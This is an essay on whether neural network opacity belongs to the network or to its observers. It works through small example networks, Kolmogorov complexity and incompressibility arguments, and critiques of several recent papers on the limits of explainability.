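# Sources of Neural Network Opacity That No Increase in Observer Intelligence Would Remove

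## Opacity, observers and what it would mean for a network itself to be opaque

An artificial neural network is a mathematical function built from many simple arithmetic units. A computer adjusts the numbers inside the units until the function does some task well, such as recognising a face or continuing a piece of text. Large networks contain billions of these numbers. The people who build a network can read every number, record every intermediate result and repeat any calculation, but they cannot say in general why a large network gives the output it does. Philosophers and computer scientists call this condition opacity, meaning that an observer cannot grasp how a process works even when every part of it is open to inspection.

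The clause about inspection separates opacity from secrecy. *Black Boxes in Black Hole Imaging* (Doboszewski and Elder, 2026) gives the example of COMPAS, a program that US courts use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. Outsiders cannot examine it because its owner keeps it private, although its documentation indicates that the model is not too complex to follow. By contrast, anyone can examine a large network with published weights, but doing so does not help much in understanding it. The puzzle is whether this difficulty is a fact about the network or about the observer.

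### A network small enough to work by hand

The basic unit of a network, also called a neuron, multiplies each input number by a separate weight, sums the products and adds another number, the bias. It then passes the total through a fixed function, and the result is the unit's activation. The most common function, the rectified linear unit (ReLU), leaves positive totals unchanged and replaces negative ones with 0. Units form layers, and the activations of one layer are the inputs of the next. Layers between the input and the output are called hidden layers.

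The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2024) describes a network that computes "exclusive or", which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. A single unit that only compares a weighted sum with a threshold cannot compute this, because it divides the input space with one straight line, and no straight line separates (0, 1) and (1, 0) from (0, 0) and (1, 1). Two hidden units, A and B, are enough. Both give each input a weight of 1, and their biases are 0 for A and −1 for B. The output unit gives A a weight of 1 and B a weight of −2, with a bias of 0.

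| Inputs | A: sum, then activation | B: sum, then activation | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0, then 0 | −1, then 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1, then 1 | 0, then 0 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1, then 1 | 0, then 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 2, then 2 | 1, then 1 | 2 − 2 = 0 |

Each row is one forward pass, a single run of the network from input to output, layer by layer. The table also shows how the network works. Unit A counts the ones, unit B stays at 0 unless both inputs are 1, and the output is that count, minus 2 when B is active. This description fully explains the network's nine numbers.

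Jurafsky and Martin simply stipulate these weights. In practice weights come from training. A loss function measures how far the network's output is from the right answer, and an algorithm moves every weight a little in the direction that lowers the loss. Stein and Raidl (2026), in *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning*, write the rule for one step roughly as follows:

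new weight = old weight − learning rate × slope of the loss with respect to that weight

Suppose that A and B are fixed as above, the output weights start at 1 and −1, and the loss is the squared error. On the input (1, 1) the activations are 2 and 1, so the output is 2 − 1 = 1 when it should be 0. The slope for each output weight is twice the error times the activation that the weight multiplies, which gives 4 for the weight on A and 2 for the weight on B. With a learning rate of 0.1, the weights become 0.6 and −1.2, and the output on (1, 1) becomes 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. But the output on (0, 1), which had been right, drops from 1 to 0.6, and a later step will have to correct it. Stein and Raidl use the term feedback for this dependence of each step on all the current weights, which earlier steps produced.

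*Apriori Knowledge in an Era of Computational Opacity* (2024) describes the training procedure as transparent, since beginners routinely program it as an exercise, and locates the opacity in the trained network. *Deep Feedforward Networks*, a textbook chapter that works through the same "exclusive or" network, notes that training would usually not arrive at clean whole-number weights, and that the result depends on the starting values. Even behaviour that fits in a four-row table can therefore have an untidy implementation. That behaviour can still be described in a sentence about counting ones, but nobody has such a sentence for a network with billions of weights.

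### Opaque to whom

The standard definitions of opacity come from the philosophy of computer simulation. Humphreys (2008), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, calls a process epistemically opaque to an agent X at a time t if X does not know everything epistemically relevant about the process at t. He calls it *essentially* epistemically opaque to X if X could not possibly know all this, "given the nature of X". What is relevant depends on the case. One mathematician may need a step in a proof spelled out while another finds it too trivial to mention.

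Both definitions refer to an agent X, as San Pedro points out in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, but X plays a different role in each. Plain epistemic opacity depends on what the agent happens to know, so study can remove it. Essential opacity depends only on what the agent is capable of knowing, so study cannot remove it, though a different agent might escape it. Humphreys makes his claim only about humans, saying that the computations in most simulations are too fast and too complex for any human or group of humans to reproduce or understand. Greif concludes in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency* that, because of the words "given the nature of X", essential opacity is not firmly grounded in the properties of the process. It is a relation between the process and some agent with real limits.

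A stronger claim is that the process is opaque to every observer, so that opacity is a property of the process itself. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning neither arises from agents' limitations nor changes with them, and so cannot be explained by them. Stein and Raidl come close to the same view about how networks learn. They observe that researchers with full access to the training process still do not understand it, and they trace this to properties of training itself, including feedback and sensitivity to how engineers randomly draw the starting weights. They cite experiments in which changing one parameter of that draw decided whether a network learned at all, and others in which such a change moved the error on new data by up to 12%. Because networks could not learn as they now do without these properties,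 Stein and Raidl conclude that some sources of opacity may be irreducible.

Their evidence supports a weaker claim than the one about every X. They grant that the learning algorithm, data and settings together already give researchers a complete and accurate representation of training. For starting weights, researchers lack "pragmatic" understanding, which is the ability to foresee the broad consequences of a choice without doing the exact calculation. Someone with a better theory or more practice could have more of it. A property may belong to the training process itself and still hinder only some observers.

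Doboszewski and Elder similarly limit their interest to opacity that comes from the complexity of a computation and "affects all users equally". But all users are human, with similar memory capacity and lifespans, so we would expect opacity to affect them equally whether it belongs to the network itself or depends on the observer's limits.

### Which properties of a network are enough to make it opaque

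Søgaard (2024), in *On the Opacity of Deep Neural Networks*, makes the most systematic attempt to trace opacity to particular properties of networks. He first distinguishes two kinds. A network is inference-opaque when "expert humans cannot, upon inspection", say why in general it goes from a given input to a given output. It is training-opaque when they cannot say how in general the training data led to its weights. Similarly, a doctor might justify a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the x-ray that looks like a tumour, which corresponds to inference, or by recalling earlier patients with identical symptoms, which corresponds to training.

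Søgaard then considers five properties that other writers have blamed for opacity. Networks are large, they compute with continuous quantities, and they are nonlinear, meaning that a change in the input need not produce a proportional change in the output. They are also "instrumental", in that nobody assigns a meaning to the hidden units in advance, and they learn incrementally from a sequence of small batches of data.

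To test one of these properties, Søgaard adds it to a model that everyone finds transparent and considers whether the model becomes opaque. Removing the property from an opaque network would be a poor test, because another source of opacity might remain, just as a book on a hard topic stays hard when an editor shortens its long sentences. Søgaard starts with a small decision tree, which is a set of nested if-then rules, and a small Naive Bayes classifier, which scores each class by multiplying simple probabilities estimated from the data.

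Three of the five properties explain neither kind of opacity. Small Naive Bayes classifiers compute with continuous probabilities and small decision trees are nonlinear, yet people follow both easily. Søgaard's example of a nonlinear tree puts red cylinders and blue boxes in one class and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other, which is the "exclusive or" pattern again. Instrumentality doesn't explain opacity either, because a hidden unit that combines two inputs need not be any stranger than mass, which can be written as volume times density.

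Size, by contrast, is enough to cause inference-opacity. Someone can accept that eight favourable words in a film review outweigh four unfavourable ones, but that kind of explanation no longer works with thousands of words on each side, and almost no reader could follow a tree with a million nested conditions. Size alone does not cause training-opacity, because each parameter in even an enormous Naive Bayes model is a simple statistic that anyone can compute from the data.

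Learning that depends on the order of the examples produces training-opacity. The two output weights in the worked example show this. Training on (1, 1) and then on (0, 1) leaves them at 0.68 and −1.2. In the opposite order, (0, 1) causes no change because the output is already right, and the weights finish at 0.6 and −1.2. Someone who inspects only the final weights cannot tell what each example contributed. Incremental learning that does not depend on order does not produce this opacity. Søgaard mentions one such algorithm, ID5R, which learns one case at a time and reaches the same decision tree whatever the order.

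One objection to the result about size is that opacity comes from several properties acting together. Søgaard replies that other learning methods are large, instrumental and incremental at once, and that people usually consider some of them transparent, such as online random forests (collections of decision trees that learn case by case). Another objection is that a long chain of nonlinear steps is hard to follow even when each step is easy. Søgaard attributes this to size as well. He may be right, but if every hard case counts as a large one, the hypothesis that no small model is inference-opaque becomes difficult to refute. Søgaard acknowledges that he has no proof that size is the only source. He also notes that one architecture may need a million parameters to express what another expresses in a thousand. The parameter count therefore depends on how a function is written down, and the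 length of the function's shortest possible description (its Kolmogorov complexity) might be a better guide.

Søgaard's result does not settle the claim about every X, because both of his definitions refer to "expert humans" and his argument about size depends on how many variables human short-term memory can hold. An observer with a larger memory would lose track only at a larger size. The argument does not establish whether some size would defeat every observer or whether the threshold keeps rising with the observer's capacity. Søgaard's closing comparison with human doctors suggests the second possibility. He writes that everything a network does during a forward pass is explicit and that one could in theory print it out, but that it is too much for "resource-bound humans".

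On training-opacity, Søgaard holds that a complete record of training would make the history accessible, though still hard to summarise. Without that record, no amount of intelligence could recover the history from the weights alone, because different histories can end in identical weights. A random draw could even produce the same network with no training at all. But the missing information is about the network's past, and the weights still determine what the network will do with its next input.

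### Three observers

The claim that a network is opaque to every X depends on which observers X includes. If X can be a being that already knows everything, the claim is false, because nothing is opaque to such a being. If X ranges only over human beings, the claim is nearly the same as Humphreys's, and few would dispute it. Three kinds of observer are useful limits for the range.

A *particular observer* is a specific person, team or machine, with its own memory, concepts, knowledge and tools. Søgaard's expert humans are particular observers, and so is any existing AI system used to interpret a network.

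A *feasible observer* is any observer, however clever, that uses no more computing time and memory than a physical machine could have. Theorists usually define this as polynomial time, meaning that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the problem. The boundary is rough, since an algorithm whose steps grow as a very high power would be useless in practice, but it excludes searches in which each additional input doubles the work.

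An *unlimited observer* is an imagined observer with no bound on time or memory, but it can still do only what an algorithm can do. This limit matters because, for some well-defined questions, no algorithm gives the correct answer in every case.

A network with 300 inputs, each 0 or 1, has 2³⁰⁰ possible combinations of input values, about 10⁹⁰, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The unlimited observer can run the network on all of them and tabulate the results, as in the four rows above, but no feasible observer can. A feasible observer would have to find structure in the weights that makes the table unnecessary. Whether such structure exists, and whether anyone could find it, will depend on the network.

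An obstacle that stops the unlimited observer also stops the other two, but the reverse does not hold. The claim that opacity belongs to the network alone is therefore, strictly speaking, a claim about the unlimited observer. For most practical purposes the feasible observer matters more, because no real gain in intelligence could remove an obstacle that stops every feasible observer. Humphreys asks which idealised knowers a philosopher may legitimately invoke, and he dismisses as "a philosophical fantasy" the suggestion that a future computer might calculate all the states of a simulation in no time. He allows arguments about what is possible in principle when they aim to show that some knowledge is impossible. By that standard, it would be informative to show that an obstacle stops the unlimited observer, but showing that the unlimited observer can overcome it would be little help to anyone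 who has to work with a real machine.

### Three things to want from a description

Even the complete table for the 300-input network would leave something out. Humphreys quotes the physicist Weinberg on a computer that follows every molecule in a glass of water. The computer would produce a mountain of tape, and someone would still have to recognise the temperature or the turbulence in it. Whether an observer has understood a network depends partly on what the observer wanted to know, which could be at least three different things.

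One is an exact account of the whole network: a description, simpler than the network, that gives the right output for every possible input. "The output is 1 when exactly one input is 1" is such an account of the small network. Mechanistic interpretability aims for accounts of this kind. *Unboxing the Black Box* (Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, 2025) defines it as the study of a network's inner computations in order to translate them into algorithms that people can understand, and adds that most current research addresses only fragments of that goal.

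Another is an approximate account over the inputs that arise. Suppose that in use the small network never receives (1, 1). Then "the output is 1 when either input is 1" will do perfectly well. Its fidelity, meaning how closely a description matches the network's behaviour over a stated set of inputs, is 100% on the inputs that occur and 75% on all four. Søgaard treats the search for accounts of this sort as a trade-off, on the model of summarising a long novel. One looks for a small stand-in that minimises

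mismatch with the original network + λ × number of parameters in the stand-in

where λ expresses how much one cares about brevity. Present methods do not do very well on both terms together. Engineers can sometimes delete 19 out of every 20 weights with little loss of performance, but for a network with a million weights that leaves 50,000, still far too many to take in. Saliency maps, which assign each part of the input a single score for its importance, are short enough to read, and the research that Søgaard cites finds them unreliable.

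The last thing an observer might want is an answer to one question, such as why the network refused a loan, whether the output would have been different without a certain word, or whether any input makes the output exceed some dangerous level. Answering such a question is often much easier than explaining the whole network. For example, we can find out whether the small network's output on (1, 1) depends on the first input by running it on (0, 1) and comparing the outputs. But a question about all possible inputs can be harder to answer than giving an approximate account of the network, because an account that is right for nearly every input may be wrong for the one that matters. The three wants therefore can't be ranked from hardest to easiest, and an obstacle to one may not affect the others.

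Anyone arguing that networks are opaque in themselves therefore has to specify which of the three observers the property they cite would stop, and which of the three things an observer might want it would prevent them from getting. For instance, a proof that no short exact account of a network exists would not by itself show that a feasible observer could not find a good approximation, or learn whether a particular output depends on a particular input.

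## Behaviour that has no short description

A proof of only a few lines shows that some networks have no short exact description. It relies on Kolmogorov complexity, a measure that Solomonoff, Kolmogorov and Chaitin developed independently in the 1960s.

### The shortest program

Choose a programming language. The Kolmogorov complexity of a string of bits x, or its description length, is the length of the shortest program that prints x and then stops:

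K(x) = the smallest number of bits in any program that prints x

For a function f, K(f) is the length of the shortest single program that returns f(x) for every input x. Running time does not count, so a program that takes a billion years is as good as one of the same length that takes a second.

*Lecture Notes on Algorithmic Information Theory* (Bédard, 2025) gives the example of the first ten billion decimal digits of π. Each digit from 0 to 9 appears about equally often, so a code that exploits only the frequencies of the digits needs more than 33 billion bits. But a program of a few lines can compute the digits from a simple infinite series that adds up to π, so they have a very short description even though they look random.

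The definition begins with the choice of a language, so the length might seem to depend on that choice. The invariance theorem limits how much. Suppose that the shortest Python program for some string has 5,000 bits. A LISP programmer can write an interpreter, which is a LISP program that reads Python and carries it out, and attach the 5,000 bits to it. If the interpreter has b bits, the LISP description has about 5,000 + b, and b is the same for every string. An interpreter for LISP written in Python does the same job in the other direction. There is therefore a constant, independent of x, such that

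|K in LISP − K in Python| ≤ constant, for every string x

The constant hardly matters for very long strings, but it can matter a great deal for short ones because it can be arbitrarily large, as *Two-Dimensional Kolmogorov Complexity and Validation of the Coding Theorem Method by Compressibility* (2012) notes. If an interpreter is several million bits long, the theorem by itself guarantees very little about a string of one million bits.

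### Too few short programs to go round

Most strings have no description much shorter than themselves. To see why, take all the strings of n bits, of which there are 2ⁿ. A description more than 10 bits shorter than the string has at most n − 11 bits, and the number of programs that short is

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 2ⁿ⁻¹¹ = 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1

There are 2ⁿ⁻¹⁰ − 1 programs shorter than n − 10 bits, and each prints at most one string. So fewer than one in 1,024 (2¹⁰) of the 2ⁿ strings of n bits have a description that short. For n = 12, there are 4,096 strings but only three programs shorter than 2 bits (the empty program, 0 and 1), so at most three strings qualify, and one in 1,024 would be four. Bédard explains that the true share is usually lower still, because some short programs never stop, some print strings of the wrong length, and some print the same string as another program. Each further bit of saving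 halves the bound.

This proof does not refer to an observer. A cleverer compression method can change which strings get short descriptions, but it cannot create more short descriptions. Description length therefore seems to be a fact about the object. *Limits of Uniform Certification in the Standard Turing Model* (2026) explicitly treats incompressibility as a property of the mathematical object, one that the invariance theorem makes independent of the choice of computational model.

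The view needs a qualification for a single finite string, because someone who has already seen the string could design a language in which the command Z prints it. The invariance theorem permits this, since its constant may be large enough to hold the whole string. More generally, how much extra description an observer needs depends on what the observer already has. Bédard writes C(x|y) for the length of the shortest program that prints x when the computer also has access to y, and this length is tiny if y is a copy of x.

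But the counting argument still holds when y is given. If any language and any body of knowledge, even all of mathematics and physics, are fixed before the string is produced by coin tosses, fewer than one string in 1,024 will have a description more than 10 bits shorter than itself, even when the description can draw on that knowledge. Allowing a choice of languages makes little difference. With a thousand languages fixed in advance, fewer than one string in a thousand would have a description more than 20 bits shorter in any of them. An observer can do better than this only with information that came from the string itself.

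### A network that stores coin tosses

A network can behave in a way that has no short description. Suppose a network has 20 inputs, each 0 or 1, and answers yes or no. The inputs have 2²⁰ (1,048,576) possible settings, and an engineer decides the answer for each one by tossing a coin.

To store the answers, the engineer gives the network one hidden unit for every setting whose answer is yes. If the setting contains k ones, the unit has a weight of 1 on those k inputs, a weight of −1 on the others and a bias of 1 − k. For that setting, the total is k + (1 − k) = 1. Any other setting differs in at least one input, and each difference lowers the total by 1, so the ReLU outputs 0. The output unit adds up the activations, giving 1 for the settings whose answer is yes and 0 for the rest.

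About half the settings will have a yes, so the network needs roughly 524,000 hidden units and 11.5 million weights and biases. Each weight and bias is a small whole number with an obvious purpose, but the network's behaviour is a string of 1,048,576 coin tosses. Any program that computes the function can be made to print this string by running it on every setting in order, which adds only a small constant to its length. So K(f) is almost certainly about a million bits. The chance that coin tosses produce a table that can be described in even 1% fewer bits is less than one in 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰. This limit applies to people, any future machine and the unlimited observer, which can run every program and will still find no short one that computes the function.

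The network in this example is also much larger than the shortest description of its behaviour. At 32 bits per number, the weights and biases take up about 369 million bits, roughly 350 times the length of the table. They are highly compressible, although the behaviour is not. The engineer made the behaviour incompressible on purpose, and trained networks may be quite different. According to a University of Oxford article on research by the physicist Ard Louis and colleagues, networks can fit almost any such table but have a strong bias towards simple ones.

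### From long descriptions to opacity

The argument that incompressibility makes a network opaque to everyone has two premises and a conclusion:

1. To understand a thing, an observer needs a description of it that is much shorter than the thing.
2. Some networks have no such description.
3. Therefore nobody can understand those networks.

The coin-toss network satisfies premise 2 if "the thing" is its behaviour, written out as a table. If "the thing" is the file of weights, the premise is false of this network, because the table is a description 350 times shorter. But replacing the weights with the table hardly seems like the progress people want from an explanation, which is an early reason to doubt premise 1.

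*The Limits of AI Explainability* (Rao, 2025) gives a general theorem that might seem to extend premise 2 to every complex network. Rao defines an AI system as any function f from inputs to outputs, and an explanation as another function g, with the same input and output sets, that approximates f and that people find interpretable. Rao measures interpretability by K(g), and g counts as simple enough if K(g) is at most some threshold k. By the *complexity gap theorem*, there is a constant c, depending only on the choice of universal machine, such that if K(g) < K(f) − c, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x.

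To prove this, suppose that g agreed with f on every input. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so K(f), the length of the shortest program that computes f, could not be greater than K(g). This contradicts the assumption that K(f) is greater. The constant c is unnecessary if both lengths are defined for the same machine.

The theorem is true, but it follows almost at once from the definition of K(f) as the length of the shortest exact description, and it doesn't establish how K(f) compares with the size of the weights. If someone added a million hidden units to the "exclusive or" network and connected them to the output with weights of 0, the network would have millions of parameters, but K(f) would be unchanged and the one-sentence explanation would still be exact. Rao infers that no perfect explanation is simpler than the model itself, which is right only if "the model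 itself" means its shortest program. Rao estimates K for neural networks from the number and precision of their weights, but this estimate comes from writing the weights out, so it is only an upper bound on K.

### Inputs that never occur

The theorem guarantees that any explanation simpler than f is wrong on at least one input, but that input may never arise. Rao therefore also considers the average error over inputs that occur with given probabilities, and argues that this too must be above zero for every simpler explanation. This is correct when every input has some chance of occurring and the outputs are discrete, but not when some inputs never occur.

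A variant of the coin-toss network is a counterexample. It answers no whenever its first input is 0 and has a stored coin toss for each of the 524,288 settings in which the first input is 1, so its description length is about half a million bits. If the first input is always 0 in use, the description "the answer is always no" is only a few bits long and has an average error of zero.

Rao's proof for this case fails because it leaves out the length of the corrections it relies on. It introduces a function f′ that matches f on the inputs that occur and does something simple elsewhere. Rao argues that f′ plus corrections for the inputs that never occur would be a description of f shorter than K(f), which is impossible. In the counterexample, the corrections need half a million bits, so there is no contradiction.

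A network in use receives only a tiny fraction of its possible inputs, so a function far simpler than the network's function f may agree with f on every input it receives. The simpler function would then be an excellent description of the network for most purposes, but not for someone worried about an attacker who searches for unusual inputs.

### Complex tasks and limited readers

Rao's theorem gives no reason to expect a large K(f) in any network that people actually use. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, try to supply one from the complexity of the task. They prove that four things cannot all hold together: the environment is complex, the system performs well in it, the explanation is short, and the explanation is completely faithful. By complete faithfulness they mean that one can compute the system's output probabilities, to any precision, from the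 explanation and the input. In outline, their inequality is

length of explanation + average surprise ≥ average description length of the right output, given the input

up to small terms. Surprise is the logarithm of the system's perplexity, a standard measure of how little probability it gave to the right output. The reasoning is that a faithful explanation can double as a code. Given the input and the explanation, one can work out which outputs the system considers likely and then specify the right one in a number of bits equal to the surprise. If the right output is complex and the surprise is low, the explanation must have contained the missing bits.

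The inequality sets only a low minimum on the length of an explanation when the output is short, because an output's description length is never much more than the length of the output. For a chatbot that writes one-page answers, the minimum can't be much longer than a page. For the coin-toss network, it is almost nothing if one takes the answers one at a time, because each answer is a single bit. It reaches a million bits only if one treats all the answers together as one long output. The minimum for a chatbot can also rise if one counts a large batch of conversations as a single input, but it rises less the more the right answers have in common.

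Suzuki and Wang also move from "long" to "not interpretable", which they justify by the limits on how much text people can read and remember. This is reasonable because they are advising regulators who write rules for human readers, but it makes their conclusion depend on a particular kind of observer, as Søgaard's argument about short-term memory did. An observer who could read and remember more could grasp a longer explanation, even though the shortest faithful explanation would stay the same length.

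Cheng (2026), in *Why the Valuable Capabilities of LLMs Are Precisely the Unexplainable Ones*, draws the stronger conclusion that no set of readable rules can describe everything a language model does. Cheng argues that such a set would amount to an expert system, the kind of program that engineers built in the 1980s by writing down specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, and that expert systems turned out much weaker than language models. But the weakness of the rule sets people have written does not show that every possible rule set is weak. The coin-toss network has a complete set of 1,048,576 if-then rules, each of them readable. Cheng also calls the parameters of language models incompressible, but offers no measurement or proof.

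### When a description is long but plain, or short but obscure

A much shorter description is neither necessary nor sufficient for understanding. The premise that it is necessary draws on the familiar experience of no longer needing a list of numbers, such as 2, 4, 8, 16, after understanding the pattern.

A telephone directory is easy to understand even though it has no short description. A computer can compress the names a little, but the numbers follow almost no pattern, and nobody could replace them with a short rule. Each entry is still plain, and a reader who knows that the entries are in alphabetical order can find any of them in seconds.

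It is hard to say what someone who knows how a directory works has failed to understand about it, though a defender of the premise may reply that people consult directories without understanding them. *New Applications of the Incompressibility Method* describes incompressible strings as patternless, because anyone could use a pattern to shorten the description. If the directory's numbers have no pattern, someone who knows how it works is not missing one. Likewise, "It looks up its input in a table of coin tosses" is a short and complete account of how the coin-toss network works. The remaining million bits record the tosses, so the 5,000th setting gives a yes only because the coin came up that way.

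The opposite case came up in *You May Want to Know About Locally Decodable Codes*, an online discussion of neural networks. Many researchers feel that understanding something means compressing it. Jake Mendel asked why a zip file of a network's weights would not then count as understanding the network. According to the post, zip probably compresses weights better than any current interpretability technique, yet having the zip file does not help anyone understand the network.

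One reply attributed the saving to the format of the numbers. Trained weights mostly follow a bell curve, and the standard format for storing numbers wastes space on values with that distribution. If so, zip should compress random numbers from the same curve about equally well, and another participant proposed this test. Another reply pointed out that zip treats the weights as a list and doesn't take into account what they do. Its example was a block of four weights, 0.587785, −0.809017, 0.809017 and 0.587785, which might look like noise in a file. Together they rotate a point in the plane by 54 degrees (the reply gives the angle as 36), and anyone who knows this can replace the four long numbers with one short one and picture the result.

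The zip file shows only that a short description is not sufficient for understanding, as Suzuki and Wang grant. This is consistent with the premise that a short description is necessary, but it weakens the main reason for accepting that premise. If compressing a thing were the same as understanding it, behaviour that cannot be compressed could not be understood. But if understanding takes something else as well, or instead, one has to find out what that is and whether incompressibility rules it out.

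The post suggests that the other ingredient is access. Someone who understands a system can answer a question about one part of it without going through everything they know, whereas recovering one piece of a zip file generally requires decompressing much of it. The post compares this ability with locally decodable codes, which let a reader recover any bit of a message from a few bits of its encoded form. If the reader can look at only two bits, the encoded form must be exponentially longer than the message. The post concludes that there may be a basic conflict between being short and being accessible.

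That conclusion rests on the wrong kind of code. Locally decodable codes have to work even after part of the encoded message has been damaged, and this protection is what makes them so long. Makhdoumi, Huang and colleagues (2013), in *On Locally Decodable Source Coding*, found that without damage, one can compress data to its entropy, the limit set by its statistical regularities, and still recover any bit by reading a number of bits that grows only as the logarithm of the data's length. If the file can be slightly larger than this limit, reading a fixed number of bits is enough, however long the data, according to the survey of results in *Compression with Privacy-Preserving Random Access* (2025). *Local Decoding in Distributed Compression* (2022) cites schemes that reach the limit and recover any symbol in constant time on a standard model of a computer. At least where the regularities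 are statistical, then, a description can be both short and easy to consult. It may be harder to consult when the short description is a program, as with the digits of π, because the program may have to run for a long time before it produces the part one wants.

One participant in the discussion also argued, it seems correctly, that the parts of a good explanation need not correspond to parts of the original file. In the rotation example, none of the four weights alone stores "54 degrees". An observer may want access to parts of the network's behaviour that no list of its weights identifies.

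### Patterns that nobody has found

If a pattern is something that allows a shorter description, it can exist without anyone knowing about it. *Real Patterns* (Dennett, 1991), a philosophical paper about whether beliefs really exist, makes this a general criterion for whether a pattern is real and illustrates it with rectangles of 900 black and white dots. Any such rectangle can be transmitted as a list of its dots, which Dennett calls the bit map and which takes 900 bits. A pattern in the dots is real if some description is more efficient than the bit map, "whether or not anyone can concoct it".

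Dennett uses the counting argument to show that giving each rectangle a name and sending only the name would save nothing overall. There are 2⁹⁰⁰ possible rectangles, so a system that can name all of them needs names of up to 900 bits.

A pattern can be present without a given observer seeing it. Dennett's rectangles contain broad vertical bars, which people notice immediately because human eyes are good at finding edges. If the same 900 bits are written as a row of hexadecimal digits, people no longer see the bars, though the description that mentions them is as efficient as before. Knowledge also affects which patterns an observer sees. Expert chess players can recall a position from a real game almost perfectly after a glance but do much worse when the pieces are placed at random, while beginners find both equally hard.

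An observer might see no pattern in a network's behaviour for two reasons. The behaviour may have a pattern that this observer cannot see but another might, or it may have no pattern at all, which by this criterion means that it is incompressible. In the second case, greater intelligence will not find a pattern. The two cases can look identical to the observer, and no general method can tell them apart, because no algorithm computes K for every string.

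Most of Dennett's rectangles also contain noise. The program that drew them first made the bars and then flipped some of the dots at random. If it flipped a quarter of them, an exact description would have to list some 225 exceptions, which takes about 730 bits even in the most efficient code, only modestly fewer than 900. But "bars, with 25% noise" takes a few words and is right about three dots out of four. Dennett holds that both are legitimate descriptions of a real pattern and that the choice depends on what one needs, such as how dangerous the errors are and how much calculation one can do. He imagines Jones and Brown betting on what the next dot will be. Jones uses a simple pattern with many errors, and Brown uses a complicated one with few. Both can get rich without either being wrong about what is there.

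A network with no short exact description can still be largely predictable from a short rule. Suppose that a network with 20 binary inputs follows a one-sentence rule on 90% of the input settings and does the opposite on a random 10%. An exact description needs about 490,000 bits to record the exceptions, but an observer who knows only the rule will predict the output correctly on 90% of the settings. The length of the exact description comes almost entirely from the exceptions, so it does not show whether the rest of the behaviour is simple.

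The coin-toss network has no such rule, and even rough accuracy takes a long description. Always answering yes gets about half the settings right. The counting in Rao's proof supports the claim that, with less than about 18% of the full table's length, or some 188,000 bits, it is extremely unlikely that any description gets more than three quarters of the settings right. Rao goes too far in arguing that any description even slightly shorter than the table will almost certainly be wrong on at least a quarter of the settings. One could store three quarters of the table and answer no to everything else, which takes about 786,000 bits and is wrong on only about an eighth of the settings.

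### Answers about one case

Questions about single cases can be answered exactly, and the incompressibility of the table as a whole does not make them harder to answer. To find how the coin-toss network responds to a given input, an observer reads the input's 20 bits as a number and looks up that entry in the table. To find which of the 20 bits made a difference, the observer compares that entry with the 20 entries whose settings differ from it in a single bit.

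Rao reaches a similar conclusion for functions with continuous inputs, where describing a function's behaviour near one point can take much less space than describing all of it. Suppose a network's output changes by at most 2 for every unit of distance between inputs, and an error of 0.1 is acceptable. Then the output at one input is an accurate enough description of the output at every input within 0.05 of it, so a single number is sufficient. Rao extends the result to larger neighbourhoods by dividing them into small regions, each with its own number. But the proof counts the bits needed to identify a region and omits those needed to store its number, so the extension fails for functions that vary irregularly from region to region.

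Even where the result holds, a short local description may not be very useful. "About the same as here" does not explain to a refused applicant why the network turned down the loan. The applicant would learn more from hearing that an extra £2,000 of income would have changed the decision. That statement is also short, and one could check it by running the network again. Suzuki and Wang recommend aiming for limited explanations like this, which cover the parts of a system's behaviour that matter for its use.

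An observer who wants an exact account of the whole can have that too, if it can be long. The table of coin tosses fits in 128 kilobytes. In general, the weights describe what a network does, so the shortest description is never longer than the weights plus a small program to run them. Any machine with room for the network therefore has room for its shortest description. Incompressibility rules out a short exact account for every observer, even an unlimited one, but an observer who could take in a million bits at once would not need a short account.

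## How short a description of a trained network can be

The argument from incompressibility is interesting only if the networks that people train and use are also incompressible, like the coin-toss network. Lillicrap and Kording (2019), in *What does it mean to understand a neural network?*, argue that they probably are, at least for hard tasks, and begin with board games.

### Tic-tac-toe, Go and balloons

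Tic-tac-toe has 255,168 possible games, yet a player who follows three rules, in order of importance, never loses. Nobody knows a comparable list for Go, in which two players place stones on a 19-by-19 grid and try to surround territory. Lillicrap and Kording suppose that in any such list, the rules after the first few would still matter a good deal. Writers of instructional books have long tried to distil the game and have largely failed. On this view, a network that plays Go well is hard to compress because the game is complex, and a network that copes with a wider range of tasks should be harder still.

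Balloons are the other example. Adults know that balloons are made of rubber or foil, that children and clowns often hold them, and that they are red in a famous song. None of this follows from general principles, so anyone who knows it must have learned it from the world and stored it. The same is true of thousands of other kinds of object.

Of the two examples, only the facts about balloons count in favour of the premise that trained networks are incompressible, because Kolmogorov complexity ignores running time. Perfect play at Go has a short description: a program containing the rules and a simple search that follows every possible continuation to its end and chooses a move that guarantees the best result. The unlimited observer could run this program, though no physical machine could finish. Perfect play seems to lack a short description that is also quick to use. The facts about balloons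 may have no short description at all, even one that takes unlimited time to use.

### The training recipe as a description

Besides the list of its weights, every trained network has another description, which is the recipe that produced it. Anyone who has the training program, the data and the random seed (the number from which a computer generates its "random" choices) can run the training again and obtain the same weights. So

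K(weights) ≤ length of program + length of data + length of seed + a constant

provided that the program gives the same result every time it runs. How useful this upper bound is depends almost entirely on the data.

A language model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each takes up 140 gigabytes, or 1.12 trillion bits. Developers train such models on trillions of words. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a model trained on 15 trillion tokens (words and pieces of words) and puts the size of that text at about 7 terabytes. That is less than half a byte per token, which is plausible only if the text is already tightly compressed. Even so, it is 50 times the size of the weights. If a better method could compress each token to a single bit, the data would still fill 1.9 terabytes. A description that includes the training data is therefore much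 longer than the weights, and the bound it gives is useless except to an observer who already has the data.

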